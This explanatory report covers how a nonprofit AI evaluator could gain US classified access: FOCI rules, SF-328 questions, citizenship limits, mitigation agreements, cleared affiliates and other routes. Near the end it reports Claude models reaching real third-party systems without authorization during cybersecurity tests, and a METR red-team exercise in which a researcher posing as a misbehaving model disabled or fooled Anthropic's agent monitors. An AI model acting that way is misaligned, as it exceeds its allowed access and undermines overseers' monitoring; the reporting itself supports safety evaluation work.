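An exclusion deals with a leader's access to secrets. DCSA still has to decide whether the leader's role puts the organization under FOCI.

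### Questions 3 and 8 on the SF-328

An organization answers "yes" to question 3 if any foreign person sits on its governing body or holds a management position. Before the 2025 revision, the question asked about "non-US citizens" and listed only high-ranking posts, according to Torres Trade Law. The switch to "foreign person" affects only US nationals who are not citizens. For example, a director from American Samoa with that status no longer triggers a "yes," but still could not serve as security officer without becoming a citizen.

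The wider definition of management positions matters more to evaluators. It now includes managers, trustees, board committee members and anyone else whose position appears in the governing documents. A foreign research manager would probably count, as would an outside expert on the audit committee.

For each foreign leader, the evaluator supplies:

- the person's name, title, duties, citizenship and immigration status
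- whether the person holds a clearance or is excluded from classified access
- the bylaws or other documents that describe the position
- any earlier professional, academic or family ties to the organization's managers or owners

Such ties are common in AI safety, a small field where many people have studied or worked together. The example evaluator answers "yes" because of both its foreign director and its chief executive.

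The answer to Question 8 is "yes" if a manager of any nationality holds a position with a foreign person or serves as its consultant or representative. A US-born director who advises the UK's AI Security Institute two days a month would require a "yes". A director born in Britain who is now a US citizen and has no foreign post would not require a "yes" to either question.

Each manager with a foreign role completes a separate disclosure statement covering their duties, any ownership, the share of working time the role takes and the average number of visits per year. The manager must also state whether they have ever registered as an agent of a foreign government. An evaluator should collect these details before it has a sponsor, because its part-time directors may have university posts or advisory roles that its staff have never recorded.

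### Naturalized and dual citizens

A naturalized citizen can prove citizenship with a naturalization certificate or a US passport, even an expired one. Officials then apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a set of 13 guidelines for deciding who may access classified information. Two of them deal mainly with foreign ties.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, concerns the pressure that someone could put on an applicant through foreign relatives, friends, business interests or property. Officials consider how close the ties are and which country they involve. An applicant can address the concern by showing that the ties are slight, or that they have much deeper ties to the United States and so would resolve any conflict in its favor.

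Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns conduct that puts another country's interests ahead of those of the United States. Dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself, nor does exercising its rights, such as voting in a foreign election. Officials need objective evidence that the person's foreign involvement conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to hide it. Failing to report a foreign passport when required, or using one to enter or leave the United States, can raise a concern. Until 2017, holding a valid foreign passport could count against an applicant, and many people gave theirs up.

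Foreign family ties can matter more than a second citizenship. Suppose an evaluator employs two US citizens. One also holds British citizenship and has parents in London. The other was born in Shanghai, lost Chinese citizenship on becoming American, and sends money to parents who work at a state university there. The researcher from Shanghai has only one citizenship but would probably face more questions. Tully Legal's *Procedural Points #5* warns that dual citizens may also find the process hard.

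Disputed contractor cases go to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which publishes its decisions without applicants' names. Its Appeal Board has long held that even ties to friendly countries can raise concerns, partly because some of them have spied on the United States for economic and technical secrets. Ties to a hostile country place a heavier burden on the applicant. In a 2006 decision, the board repeated its general rule that a good record of following security procedures does not outweigh risky foreign ties. It recognized an exception for people who had made significant contributions to national security in dangerous conditions, but few AI researchers could qualify for it.

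These decisions overrepresent difficult cases, since most applicants never need a hearing. The 98% success rate reported by the office's director covers all applicants, so it doesn't show how people with foreign ties fare. An evaluator can reasonably put a naturalized or dual citizen forward for a key post, but it should have another candidate ready if the person has close family in a hostile country and the project has a tight schedule.

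### Limited access for people who are not citizens

A foreign researcher can occasionally see classified information under a limited access authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, this authorization is not a clearance. It covers one program or project, goes no higher than Secret and ends with the work. If the researcher sees classified information outside the approved scope, the government treats that as a compromise.

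Under section 117.10 of the NISPOM rule (eCFR), a non-citizen researcher can get access to classified information only if a specific government contract urgently needs the researcher's unusual skills and no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the agency must approve the request. Before applying, the employer needs an approved plan for controlling what the researcher can see, and either a written decision that the government may disclose the information to this person or an export license approved by the State Department. The researcher then undergoes a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret clearances. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait.

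The authorization cannot cover:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as the material that protects government codes
- information that the United States has not cleared for release to the researcher's country

These limits exclude much of the classified work that AI evaluators might do. Tests of nuclear weapon knowledge are likely to involve Restricted Data. The NSA, which works mainly on intelligence and communications security, helped develop the classified cyber benchmark. A Dutch expert on model testing might still qualify for a Secret project that involved no Restricted Data, intelligence or communications security information, such as testing a military logistics system.

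The example evaluator's chief executive could not use this route to become the senior management official, because that post requires full eligibility at the organization's clearance level. A foreign employee who needs to enter a site but not see anything classified should ask the agency for permission instead.

### Choices for the example evaluator

The example evaluator can keep its foreign director if it excludes that person from classified access and someone else chairs the board. Its Dutch chief executive cannot be the senior management official under an ordinary facility clearance. The board can appoint a US citizen as chief executive, split the current job, or wait for the chief executive to become a US citizen.

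Appointing a new chief executive is the clearest way to settle who is in charge, but the evaluator may lose the person whom donors and AI developers trust most. The change is faster if the candidate already has a current clearance, because the government can generally rely on the earlier investigation. If a candidate without a current clearance needs classified access from the first day, the evaluator can request the investigation before employment begins, once it has made a written offer and the candidate has accepted in writing. The job must then start within 45 days of the clearance being granted.

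Dividing the job may let the Dutch executive stay as head of research or public spokesperson while a US citizen runs operations as senior management official. The US citizen must have ultimate authority over the facility's operations, including the power to order security measures, and should report directly to the board. DCSA would have good reason to reject the arrangement if the Dutch executive could overrule or dismiss the US citizen. The Dutch executive would probably still be listed as key management personnel and would need an exclusion.

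The Dutch executive therefore could not control the classified team's budget or choose its staff. That might be a small loss if most of the evaluator's research were unclassified, but the executive would have little left to lead if the classified contract were its main project. The evaluator could instead put the classified work in a separately cleared affiliate with its own leaders.

Naturalization would remove the citizenship barrier, though the chief executive would still need a personnel clearance. Permanent residents can usually apply after five years, or after three if they are married to and living with a US citizen. Dutch adults who choose another citizenship generally lose their Dutch one, with exceptions for some people, including some who are married to a citizen of the new country. Because the decision could have serious personal consequences, the board should not press for it.

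The board could also divide the job now and reverse the change later. Once the Dutch executive became a US citizen and applied for a clearance, the board could reappoint them as chief executive with a temporary exclusion.

The NISPOM rule has one exception for foreign leaders. When an organization under FOCI cannot or will not accept mitigation, the government may grant it a limited clearance for one narrow contract. Key management personnel other than the facility security officer may then be citizens of the country the FOCI comes from. Usually, that country must have an industrial security agreement with the United States and vouch for them. The exception fits this evaluator badly because the evaluator is a charity with a Dutch head and donors from Norway, Canada and Switzerland. It would better suit a US subsidiary of a Dutch company.

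For a single agency project, dividing the job is probably the least disruptive choice, as long as the Dutch executive is willing to give up final authority. If everyone expects that person to keep running the evaluator informally, the board should appoint a new head or decline the classified work.

### When an employer may require citizenship

An evaluator cannot restrict every job to US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four employees from discriminating by citizenship status in recruiting, hiring or firing. The ban protects citizens, US nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible.

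People on temporary work visas do not have the same protection against citizenship discrimination, but federal law does protect them against discrimination based on national origin. It also protects naturalized citizens, so an evaluator could not reject an American applicant merely because she was born in China.

An employer may require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This exception covers the facility security officer and jobs that need a personnel clearance. It does not justify requiring citizenship for a whole team of 12 when only two members will handle classified material. A private developer's preference for American testers is not enough either, because the contract exception applies only to federal, state and local government contracts.

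Employers have paid for misreading these rules. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after limiting a document-review project to US citizens because it mistakenly believed arms-export rules required it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 over claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking export compliance. An evaluator should keep the proof of citizenship it collects for clearances separate from its checks of every new employee's right to work.

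The exception also affects when the example evaluator can replace its chief executive. Once an agency has sponsored it for classified work, the evaluator can cite a regulation that requires its chief executive to be cleared. Its defense would be weaker if it dismissed the Dutch executive earlier, only to appeal to a possible sponsor. The board should get employment advice before making the change and might make the new appointment conditional on sponsorship.

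### Foreign nationals in AI research

Foreign nationals make up a large share of the people an evaluator might hire. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, because some of these researchers had since become US citizens and some Americans study abroad.

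The National Science Board has reported that people on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science. They cannot get a personnel clearance until they become citizens, which usually takes years.

An evaluator can still employ these researchers on unclassified work. In any case, the NISPOM rule requires contractors to request clearances for as few people as the work needs and forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. An evaluator with 40 employees might therefore clear six and leave the other 34 on unclassified projects. If two of the six left, the agency's project might have to wait while their replacements went through investigations.

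## Reducing foreign influence in an organization that has no shareholders

An evaluator with foreign donors or leaders can still get a facility clearance if it limits what they can do. The evaluator negotiates this mitigation with DCSA after DCSA finds that it is under FOCI. The best-known measures are designed for influence from a foreign shareholder, so a charity has to rely mostly on less familiar ones.

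### How the government weighs foreign influence

Section 117.11 of the NISPOM rule directs DCSA to weigh eight factors. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, section 2004.34 of the government-wide regulation, lists them for every agency in the program. The right-hand column below applies them to a charity.

| Factor | What it could mean for a charity |
|---|---|
| Record of economic or government espionage against US targets | Mainly the record of the country that a donor or leader comes from |
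| Enforcement actions for transferring technology without authorization | A penalty for sending export-controlled model files abroad |
| Compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts | Tax filings, grant terms and confidentiality agreements with developers |
| Type and sensitivity of the information | Nuclear weapon data raises more concern than a Secret test of a logistics system |
| Source, nature and extent of the FOCI | Who holds the power, whether it comes from a board seat, a veto or money, and how much of the charity it reaches |
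| Security and information-exchange agreements with the foreign country | A donor from a country that already shares secrets with the United States is easier to accept |
| Ownership or control by a foreign government | A state grant matters more if the state can also direct the work |
| Any other sign that a foreign interest could control or influence the organization | A founder abroad whom the staff still consult on every large decision |

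Officials consider the factors together, and the regulation gives no scores or weights. A small gift from a hostile country could therefore cause more trouble than a large one from an ally such as Norway.

Officials may also examine where a donor's own money comes from. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for government staff last amended in 2021, tells them to consider the foreign interest's home country and any other country that supplies much of its revenue. If the example evaluator's Swiss foundation got much of its revenue from a Chinese manufacturer's dividends, DCSA could ask about China. DCSA also requests counterintelligence assessments, and it doesn't release its internal deliberations without permission from the agencies concerned, so an evaluator might never learn exactly why a particular donor worried officials.

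Most of the factors favor the example evaluator. The Netherlands, Norway and Canada are NATO allies, and the evaluator has no record of violations. It is weakest on the fifth factor, because a Dutch chief executive runs it, and less so on the seventh, because one of its funders is a Canadian government body.

### What happens after a finding of FOCI

Under the Department of Defense manual, an organization has 30 calendar days from DCSA's notice to submit a FOCI action plan describing its proposed measures. If it misses the deadline, DCSA stops processing the clearance. DCSA has 30 days to respond to the plan and gives the agencies that want the work 30 days to object. An organization that disputes the finding or the measures can appeal in writing to DCSA's director within 30 days.

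Those steps could take three months if done one after another, twice DCSA's new target average of 45 days. Jones found that DCSA does not report how long the whole mitigation process takes, and that the ranges of six to eighteen months in vendors' articles have no traceable primary source. A charity whose board meets quarterly should have a draft plan ready before the notice arrives.

FOCI can also arise after an evaluator has its clearance. A large foreign contract requires a report to DCSA and possibly mitigation, according to a podcast by the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). DCSA may let the clearance continue while it and the evaluator negotiate in good faith, provided no classified information is at risk. Alternatively, it can invalidate the clearance in the meantime, which cuts the evaluator off from new classified contracts and material.

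### Five instruments for foreign owners

Five standard instruments deal with foreign ownership. The table draws on DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* and section 2004.34.

| Instrument | When DCSA uses it | Who sits on the board | Effect on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner has too few votes to elect a director | No representative of the owner | No added limit |
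| Security control agreement | The owner can name a director but does not control the company | The owner's representative and at least one outside director | No added limit |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner's representatives and a larger number of outside directors | The most sensitive categories may need a further approval |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three proxy holders who cast the owner's votes, and no representative of the owner | No added limit |
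| Voting trust agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three trustees who also take legal title to the owner's stake | No added limit |

In DCSA's examples, a resolution may be enough when a British citizen holds 10% of the voting stock and has no right to a board seat. A security control agreement would be needed when a Danish corporation holds 25% and has the right to appoint a director.

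Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold clearances at the organization's level. They must have had no earlier involvement with the organization, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Under a proxy or voting trust agreement, the proxy holders or trustees run the company without consulting the owner, except on a few basic matters such as selling most of its assets, merging it or dissolving it.

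The further approval required under a special security agreement is a national interest determination. It applies to "proscribed information": Top Secret material, Restricted Data, communications security material, sensitive compartmented information and special access programs. The NSA must agree for communications security material, and the Energy Department must agree for Restricted Data. Jones puts the minimum wait at 60 days when a second agency must agree. An evaluator under this agreement could therefore have trouble taking part in nuclear tests. Proxy and voting trust agreements avoid this problem because the foreign owner gives up almost all its power.

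The instruments for reducing foreign influence fit a charity poorly, because it has no voting stock for trustees to hold and a foundation that gives it money has no votes to hand over. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a guide by a DCSA official, matches instruments to cases by whether the foreign stake is a minority or a majority and whether it brings control or representation, but a donor's gift is not an ownership stake.

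The ownership rules can still apply to a charity, however. The Department of Defense manual treats FOCI as an ownership concern whenever a foreign interest can control or influence the appointment of even one trustee "by any means." If a charity's bylaws let a foreign founding organization elect two of five trustees, DCSA could reasonably treat the founder like the Danish corporation and ask for a security control agreement. If the founder elected three, DCSA might want a special security agreement. Amending the bylaws would usually be simpler, although the founder may have to consent.

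The manual's wording, read literally, also raises a problem for the example evaluator. Many charity boards choose their own new members, so a foreign director can vote on who joins. DCSA seems unlikely to treat one vote in five as ownership, but the evaluator can remove the doubt by leaving nominations and board elections to its four citizen directors.

### Measures for influence without ownership

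Section 2004.34 states that measures for control or influence differ from those for ownership, and lists them separately. The list for control or influence is more useful to a charity because most of it concerns money, contracts and internal organization. DCSA can also combine measures or accept others, provided they keep unauthorized people away from classified information and stop the foreign interest from harming classified work.

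#### Grant terms and appointment rights

One listed measure is to change or end agreements with foreign interests. For a charity, this mostly means rewriting grant letters to remove any approval, veto or appointment rights that require a "yes" to question 4 of the SF-328, along with any right to inspect working files. The letters can normally still state the grant's purpose, require a yearly financial report and let the donor recover money spent for other purposes.

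Suppose the Swiss foundation's agreement for biological risk tests gave it a vote on which models to test. The amended agreement could keep the $0.8 million and the subject but give the evaluator sole authority over models, methods, staff and publication. The evaluator should have the foundation sign the amendment. A private promise from the foundation never to use its vote would not help, because unused power still counts as FOCI.

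Some donors will refuse. A government funder may have standard terms that its program officer cannot change, and the Canadian body might need months for legal review. The evaluator could then move that grant to a project unrelated to any classified work, or give it up.

#### Foreign income

An organization can also diversify or reduce its foreign income. The regulation sets no target, and the 5% and 15% thresholds on the SF-328 are for reporting and do not limit how much foreign income an organization may keep.

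If the example evaluator nevertheless wanted to bring its foreign share from 15% to below 10%, it could keep all three foreign funders and raise more than $10 million in new American money, which would take its revenue above $30 million. Or it could give up the Norwegian donor's $1.2 million, which would leave $1.8 million in foreign income out of $18.8 million, or 9.6%. Giving up the gift would be much faster, but the evaluator would lose a supporter who may have asked for nothing in return.

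A charity can often do better with the next measure on the list, showing that it is financially viable without foreign interests. The example evaluator has $17 million in American revenue. Its board could adopt a fallback budget of that size and keep $3 million in reserve, enough to replace a full year of foreign income. It could also pay the classified team entirely from American sources, so that losing a foreign donor would not affect the team's work. These steps would let the evaluator keep its foreign donors while giving DCSA evidence that they have little leverage.

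The regulation also mentions resolving "problem debt." Few charities borrow abroad, but some foundations make recoverable grants, which the charity must repay if a project succeeds or misses its goals. An evaluator behind on repayment could refinance the debt with an American bank or ask the foundation to forgive it in writing.

#### Oversight by citizen directors

The remaining measures change who supervises the classified work. An organization can assign specific oversight duties to independent board members or set up a special executive committee for matters that affect classified contracts. It can also separate the team that does the work from the rest of the organization, physically or organizationally. The Department of Defense manual adds appointing a technology control officer, a role the security officer might also fill at a small evaluator.

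At the example evaluator, two citizen directors with no ties to the foreign funders could oversee the classified team's budget, hiring and security. The directors would need clearances only if they had to see classified material. The team could work in locked rooms on its own network, or entirely at the agency's site.

These measures do not relax the citizenship rule for cleared management posts, and the manual also requires the people in those posts to live in the United States.

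#### The special board resolution

DCSA often puts such measures into a special board resolution. ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by a company that sells compliance services, calls this the most common FOCI action plan and the most likely outcome for an organization with no foreign owner on its board. Jones warns against relying on vendors' totals because no federal source publishes how many cleared facilities operate under mitigation. But Kitzman's guide also links the resolution to risks that are "operational and related to influence," which describes a charity's situation well.

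According to ISI, DCSA's template for the resolution has four schedules, covering foreign owners or members, foreign creditors, entities the organization controls, and foreign suppliers on classified contracts. The board must keep the listed owners, creditors and suppliers away from classified and export-controlled information, and out of positions that could affect classified contracts.

The organization also writes a technology control plan, which protects export-controlled information, and a quality management plan, which explains how it stops foreign software or products from putting classified work at risk. An evaluator that used a Chinese company's downloadable model as a testing tool would have to address that use in the quality management plan. Each year the organization certifies to DCSA that the resolution and schedules are still accurate.

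The template has no schedule for donors. A charity would probably have to propose one listing each foreign donor's name, country, share of revenue and rights under the grant. ISI notes that organizations negotiate these resolutions with DCSA, so an evaluator could suggest wording that fits. It might also agree with DCSA on how to handle small online gifts, since a schedule of several thousand foreign donors would soon be out of date.

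### A separate cleared affiliate

An evaluator that expects regular classified work can move it into a separate charity or company with its own clearance. The original charity keeps its foreign donors, foreign staff and public research. The affiliate has its own U.S.-citizen leaders, cleared staff, computer systems and income from American sources.

DCSA can still examine the affiliate's parent. *Required Documentation*, 2013 guidance from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, required an uncleared American parent to submit its own SF-328 and a list of its key management personnel. A parent under FOCI because of its donors or directors could pass that influence on through its power over the affiliate. If the example evaluator's full board elected the affiliate's directors, the board's foreign member would have a say in who ran the classified work.

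The affiliate's bylaws could therefore give the parent only a few powers. Under a proxy agreement, a foreign owner keeps its say over mergers, dissolution, bankruptcy and the sale of most assets. The parent could keep the same rights, and the affiliate's board could choose its successors, hire staff, accept contracts and set the budget. The two boards might share a citizen director, but a majority of the affiliate's directors should have no role at the parent.

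The parent could still receive the affiliate's accounts, headcount and unclassified reports, and the title of a classified contract if the agency allowed it, but not classified results. The 2013 guidance also required a US parent to be formally excluded from classified access when the subsidiary had no FOCI, or had only a board resolution or security control agreement. The parent would then not need its own clearance.

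Shared services are the hardest part for a small organization. Two affiliated charities would normally share an office, a payroll clerk and an email system. DCSA generally forbids a cleared company to share premises with a foreign parent and requires advance approval of shared services. An American charity is not a foreign parent, but if it is under FOCI, DCSA could ask for similar separation. Researchers who worked for both charities would also need clear rules about which computer to use and what they could discuss with foreign colleagues.

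Universities have set up affiliates of this general kind. The University of Arizona created its Applied Research Corporation in 2018 for national security research. According to Laser Focus World's *University of Arizona launches new defense research corporation UA-ARC*, it was a separate legal entity whose members were the university's president and provost. They elected a board that included university representatives and independent directors. The corporation had 14 employees and spent about $7.0 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's summary of its tax filings, *University of Arizona Applied Research Corporation*. The university replaced it this year with a new institute, according to *University of Arizona Launches Kyl Institute for National Security* (Jamison, 2026).

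The Arizona case shows that a nonprofit can create a small affiliate for defense research, but it does not show that the affiliate solved a FOCI problem. The University of Arizona holds its own facility clearance. Its president and provost also kept the power to elect the affiliate's board, which would be a weakness if the university itself were under FOCI.

Purdue University's charitable foundation, Purdue Research Foundation, also has a nonprofit subsidiary. Its *National Security and Public Health* describes the subsidiary, National Security Leadership LLC, which the foundation formed in 2017 to support defense-related work. Purdue University's *Classified Information (I.A.7)* requires people to notify the university's security office before they begin classified work at the university or its affiliates. An evaluator could adopt a similar rule and have the notices go to a cleared officer,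 so that the parent's foreign leaders do not receive them.

### Options for the example evaluator

This section assumes the example evaluator has already put a US citizen in charge and formally excluded its foreign director from classified access. It still has $3 million in foreign income and a foreign vote on its board. If the grant letters give the three funders no power over the evaluator's work, DCSA might find that the evaluator is not under FOCI. If DCSA does find FOCI, the evaluator has several options. No agency publishes what they cost a charity, so the entries below are rough judgments.

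| Option | Cost | Delay | Effect on the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the grant letters | Legal fees, and perhaps a lost grant | Weeks or months, depending on the donors | Small; the evaluator gains freedom from its donors |
| Special board resolution with a committee of citizen directors | Staff time for plans and yearly certificates | One or two board meetings, then negotiation with DCSA | Moderate for the classified team, small for everyone else |
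| Replace all foreign income | $3 million a year in new fundraising | Probably a year or more | Large if the money does not arrive |
| Separate cleared affiliate | A second board, security staff, systems and audit | Probably the longest, since the affiliate needs its own sponsor | Large at first, but public research can stay open to foreign staff |
| Security control agreement | Outside directors, a security committee and several written plans | Time to find and clear the directors | Large; government-approved directors join the main board |

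For one agency project, the evaluator should rewrite the letters first and offer DCSA the special board resolution, supported by the $17 million fallback budget. It can do most of this before it has a sponsor. Giving up all foreign money would be excessive. If DCSA objected to a particular donor, the evaluator would only need to drop that one.

The affiliate makes sense if agencies want classified tests every year. An affiliate as large as Arizona's would cost more than a third of the example evaluator's budget. One with six cleared researchers working at a government site would cost far less but would still need a security officer and a board.

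A security control agreement would be appropriate only if a foreign body had a right to board seats and refused to give it up.

Delay could become a bigger problem for all these options. According to ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work*, the Defense Department expects its proposed rule on unclassified contracts to raise DCSA's yearly FOCI caseload from about 2,000 to about 41,000. A charity with an unusual structure and a donor schedule it designed itself would compete for the agency's attention with thousands of ordinary companies.

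### Does mitigation make an evaluator less independent of the government?

People rely on outside evaluators partly because neither developers nor officials control their conclusions. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model the Pentagon has just adopted can deceive its operators. The evaluator's directors might hesitate to publish the finding if some of them had needed the Pentagon's approval to join the board and a Pentagon agency was about to conduct the evaluator's yearly review.

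The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) gives some support to this worry. The agency planned to withhold or withdraw approval of outside directors who could not do the job effectively, and it wrote that boards under FOCI agreements must be ready "to serve multiple masters." It also expected outside directors to advise on strategy, finances and programs between meetings, which goes well beyond guarding files.

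The agency cannot approve or reject the other directors, but it planned to consider the makeup of the whole board when judging nominees. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes the outside directors' duty as serving the company's interests in a way "consistent with the national security concerns of the United States." ISI quotes security consultant Paul Michaels describing these directors as "tasked to look out for DCSA's interests."

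Defenders of the system can reply that the measures control access to classified information, not an evaluator's findings. Section 2004.34 supports this description of the measures' purpose. The measures must deny access to unauthorized people and stop a foreign interest from harming classified work, and nothing in the section lets officials edit a report or choose a conclusion. The 2018 paper also requires outside directors to exercise independent judgment. It describes withdrawal of approval as a last resort, after notice and a chance to respond.

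But neither document protects an evaluator's right to publish. An outside director is a full board member and so can vote if the board decides whether to release a report. ISI also quotes a provision of the NISPOM rule that lets DCSA impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it considers necessary to protect classified information and contracts. An evaluator would have to write its own protection, for example by giving its research staff final say over unclassified findings and limiting the security committee to checking for classified content.

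The objection is also weaker for a typical charity than for a foreign-owned company. Section 2004.34 requires government-cleared outside directors, a security oversight body and a yearly meeting with officials only under the four agreements that deal with ownership. A charity with a special board resolution chooses its own directors. It still files annual certifications and compliance reports, and DCSA still inspects it, but DCSA would also inspect an evaluator with no foreign ties.

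Classified work limits an evaluator's independence more than foreign-influence mitigation does. The agency that commissions a test can classify the results or decline to renew the contract, whoever the evaluator's donors are. Doing the classified work in a separate affiliate gives some protection, because the parent can keep publishing about the same models from unclassified evidence and has no cleared staff who might accidentally disclose classified information.

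Mitigation could still increase the government's financial influence. If the example evaluator replaced its $3 million in foreign income with an agency contract of the same size, the US government would supply 15% of its revenue. The evaluator would no longer report any foreign income on its SF-328, but it would have a new reason to avoid offending the agency.

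## Other routes to sensitive access for evaluators without a US clearance

An evaluator that can't find an agency to sponsor it, or decides that a clearance would cost too much, can still contribute to sensitive tests by lending staff to the government, working with a cleared organization or getting access from an AI developer. An evaluator based abroad may be able to use its own country's clearance system. Whoever grants access has a large say in what the evaluator can publish.

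| Route | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Who controls the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend staff to an agency or cleared contractor | Nothing classified, because only the borrowed person has access | Its own unclassified work, sometimes after the agency reviews it | The agency |
| Work alongside a cleared partner | The unclassified part of the project | Its own findings, within the terms of the partnership | The partner, and the agency behind any classified part |
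| Design tests that a cleared team runs | Its own tests and any results the agency releases | Its methods and the released results | The agency |
| Review a developer's systems or reports | Company secrets, in some cases very extensive ones | Its conclusions, after any cuts the developer can require | The developer |
| Use an allied country's clearance | Classified information that its own government holds or receives | What the governments release | Its own government, and the United States for American information |

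### Lending people to the government

An agency can bring in one of an evaluator's researchers without granting the evaluator a facility clearance. The researcher needs a personnel clearance and so must ordinarily be a US citizen, but the evaluator does not have to file an SF-328 or replace a foreign chief executive. The example evaluator could lend an American researcher and keep its Dutch chief executive.

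The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, FFRDCs and some nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An evaluator that has worked only for AI companies might not qualify, so it should ask the agency early. The researcher either takes a temporary federal appointment or stays on the evaluator's payroll as a detailee. The agency directs the work either way and can repay some or all of a detailee's salary.

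Part-time arrangements are also possible. An agency can appoint an outside expert as a special government employee for up to 130 days in any 365, enough for two days a week all year. A cleared contractor can also hire a researcher as an individual consultant. Under the NISPOM rule, the consultant is treated as the contractor's employee for security purposes and can't keep classified material at home or at the evaluator's office. If the contractor hired the evaluator itself rather than the researcher, the evaluator would be a subcontractor and need its own facility clearance for any classified access.

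Lending a researcher to an agency benefits the evaluator less than it might expect. Suppose the example evaluator lends a researcher to the NSA for a year to work on the classified cyber benchmark. When she returns, she cannot tell her colleagues whether their public tests resemble it, and even advice to make the tests harder might reveal something about it. Agreements for access to intelligence sources usually require people to submit related writing for government review, and the duty lasts for life. The evaluator could keep her off its public reports about the same models, or accept that an agency might delay those reports.

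Federal conflict-of-interest law also applies to her. While she is a detailee, she generally cannot take part in a government decision that would affect the evaluator's finances, such as choosing who gets the next testing contract. Lending people therefore suits an evaluator that mainly wants to improve government tests, but it does little for one that wants to publish its own findings.

### Canary, the METR and RAND partnership

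RAND has the clearances that most evaluators lack, but published accounts of its project with METR describe the two organizations working in parallel, not sharing classified access. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors committed about $38 million to Canary, the collaboration to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share, about $17 million, was for measuring how well AI systems act as autonomous agents and for helping companies and governments run such tests. RAND worked mostly on whether people could misuse the systems.

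RAND's *Canary* adds that the project includes biosecurity research and aims to produce transparent methods for testing models before release. RAND also paid for related research from its discretionary funds. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) similarly describes the project as a plan for rigorous safety evaluations of new systems.

None of these accounts mentions classified work, and the plan to share results with the wider AI community suggests the work was unclassified. Canary's philanthropic funding also could not have supported a clearance for METR. RAND may have used what it learned from Canary in classified projects for its government sponsors, but there is no public sign that METR took part in any.

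A partner's clearance does not cover the organizations it works with. If RAND took on a classified model test and wanted METR's help, METR would have to work only on the unclassified part or get its own clearance as a subcontractor. The example evaluator could still benefit from such a partnership because the partner's cleared staff could, if the agency allowed it, point out which unclassified problems agencies care about. The contract should state which methods the evaluator owns and may publish, in case the partner later uses them in classified work.

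### Designing tests for a cleared team to run

An uncleared group can write tests and give them to people with the clearances and secure computers to run them. The government already has such teams. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's center would test the three companies' models in classified environments, including versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, suggests in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors may help most in specialized or classified areas.

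The example evaluator might write 200 tasks on breaking into computer networks, together with the software that runs them, the scoring rules and a set of practice results. A national laboratory could check that it got the same practice results, add 50 classified tasks about real military systems and run the whole set. The evaluator would never see the added tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions an open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, which a cleared team could use for this work without METR's involvement.

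The weak point is that the designers can't see what went wrong. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, or that a broken tool stopped it from finishing. Testers usually find out by reading transcripts of the run, but if the run is classified, the transcripts may be too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better "harness", the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A cleared team that swapped the evaluator's harness for its own could therefore get quite different scores from the same tasks.

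Mistakes also happen at the handover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Nothing in these tests was classified, so Anthropic could examine the transcripts and publish an account. If a similar mistake happened in a classified run, the test's designer might never learn of it.

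An evaluator can reduce these problems by agreeing with the agency in advance on what it will get back. A useful minimum would be a list of software failures, confirmation of which version the cleared team ran, and an unclassified summary of the scores if officials can release one. The evaluator should also ask whether the agency will treat the test designs as government information. If the agency commissions the designs, it may be able to classify them, and the evaluator could lose the right to publish its own method.

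Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) tries to influence government tests even earlier. It advises the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to set acceptable failure rates and a minimum testing procedure before a test starts, then compare the results with those rates when deciding whether to deploy a system. It also suggests including tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) in the success criteria of prototype agreements. An evaluator can give this kind of advice without a clearance but has no way to check whether officials followed it.

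### Reviewing a developer from the inside

Most nonprofits are more likely to get sensitive access from an AI developer than from a government agency. In March 2026, a METR researcher finished three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

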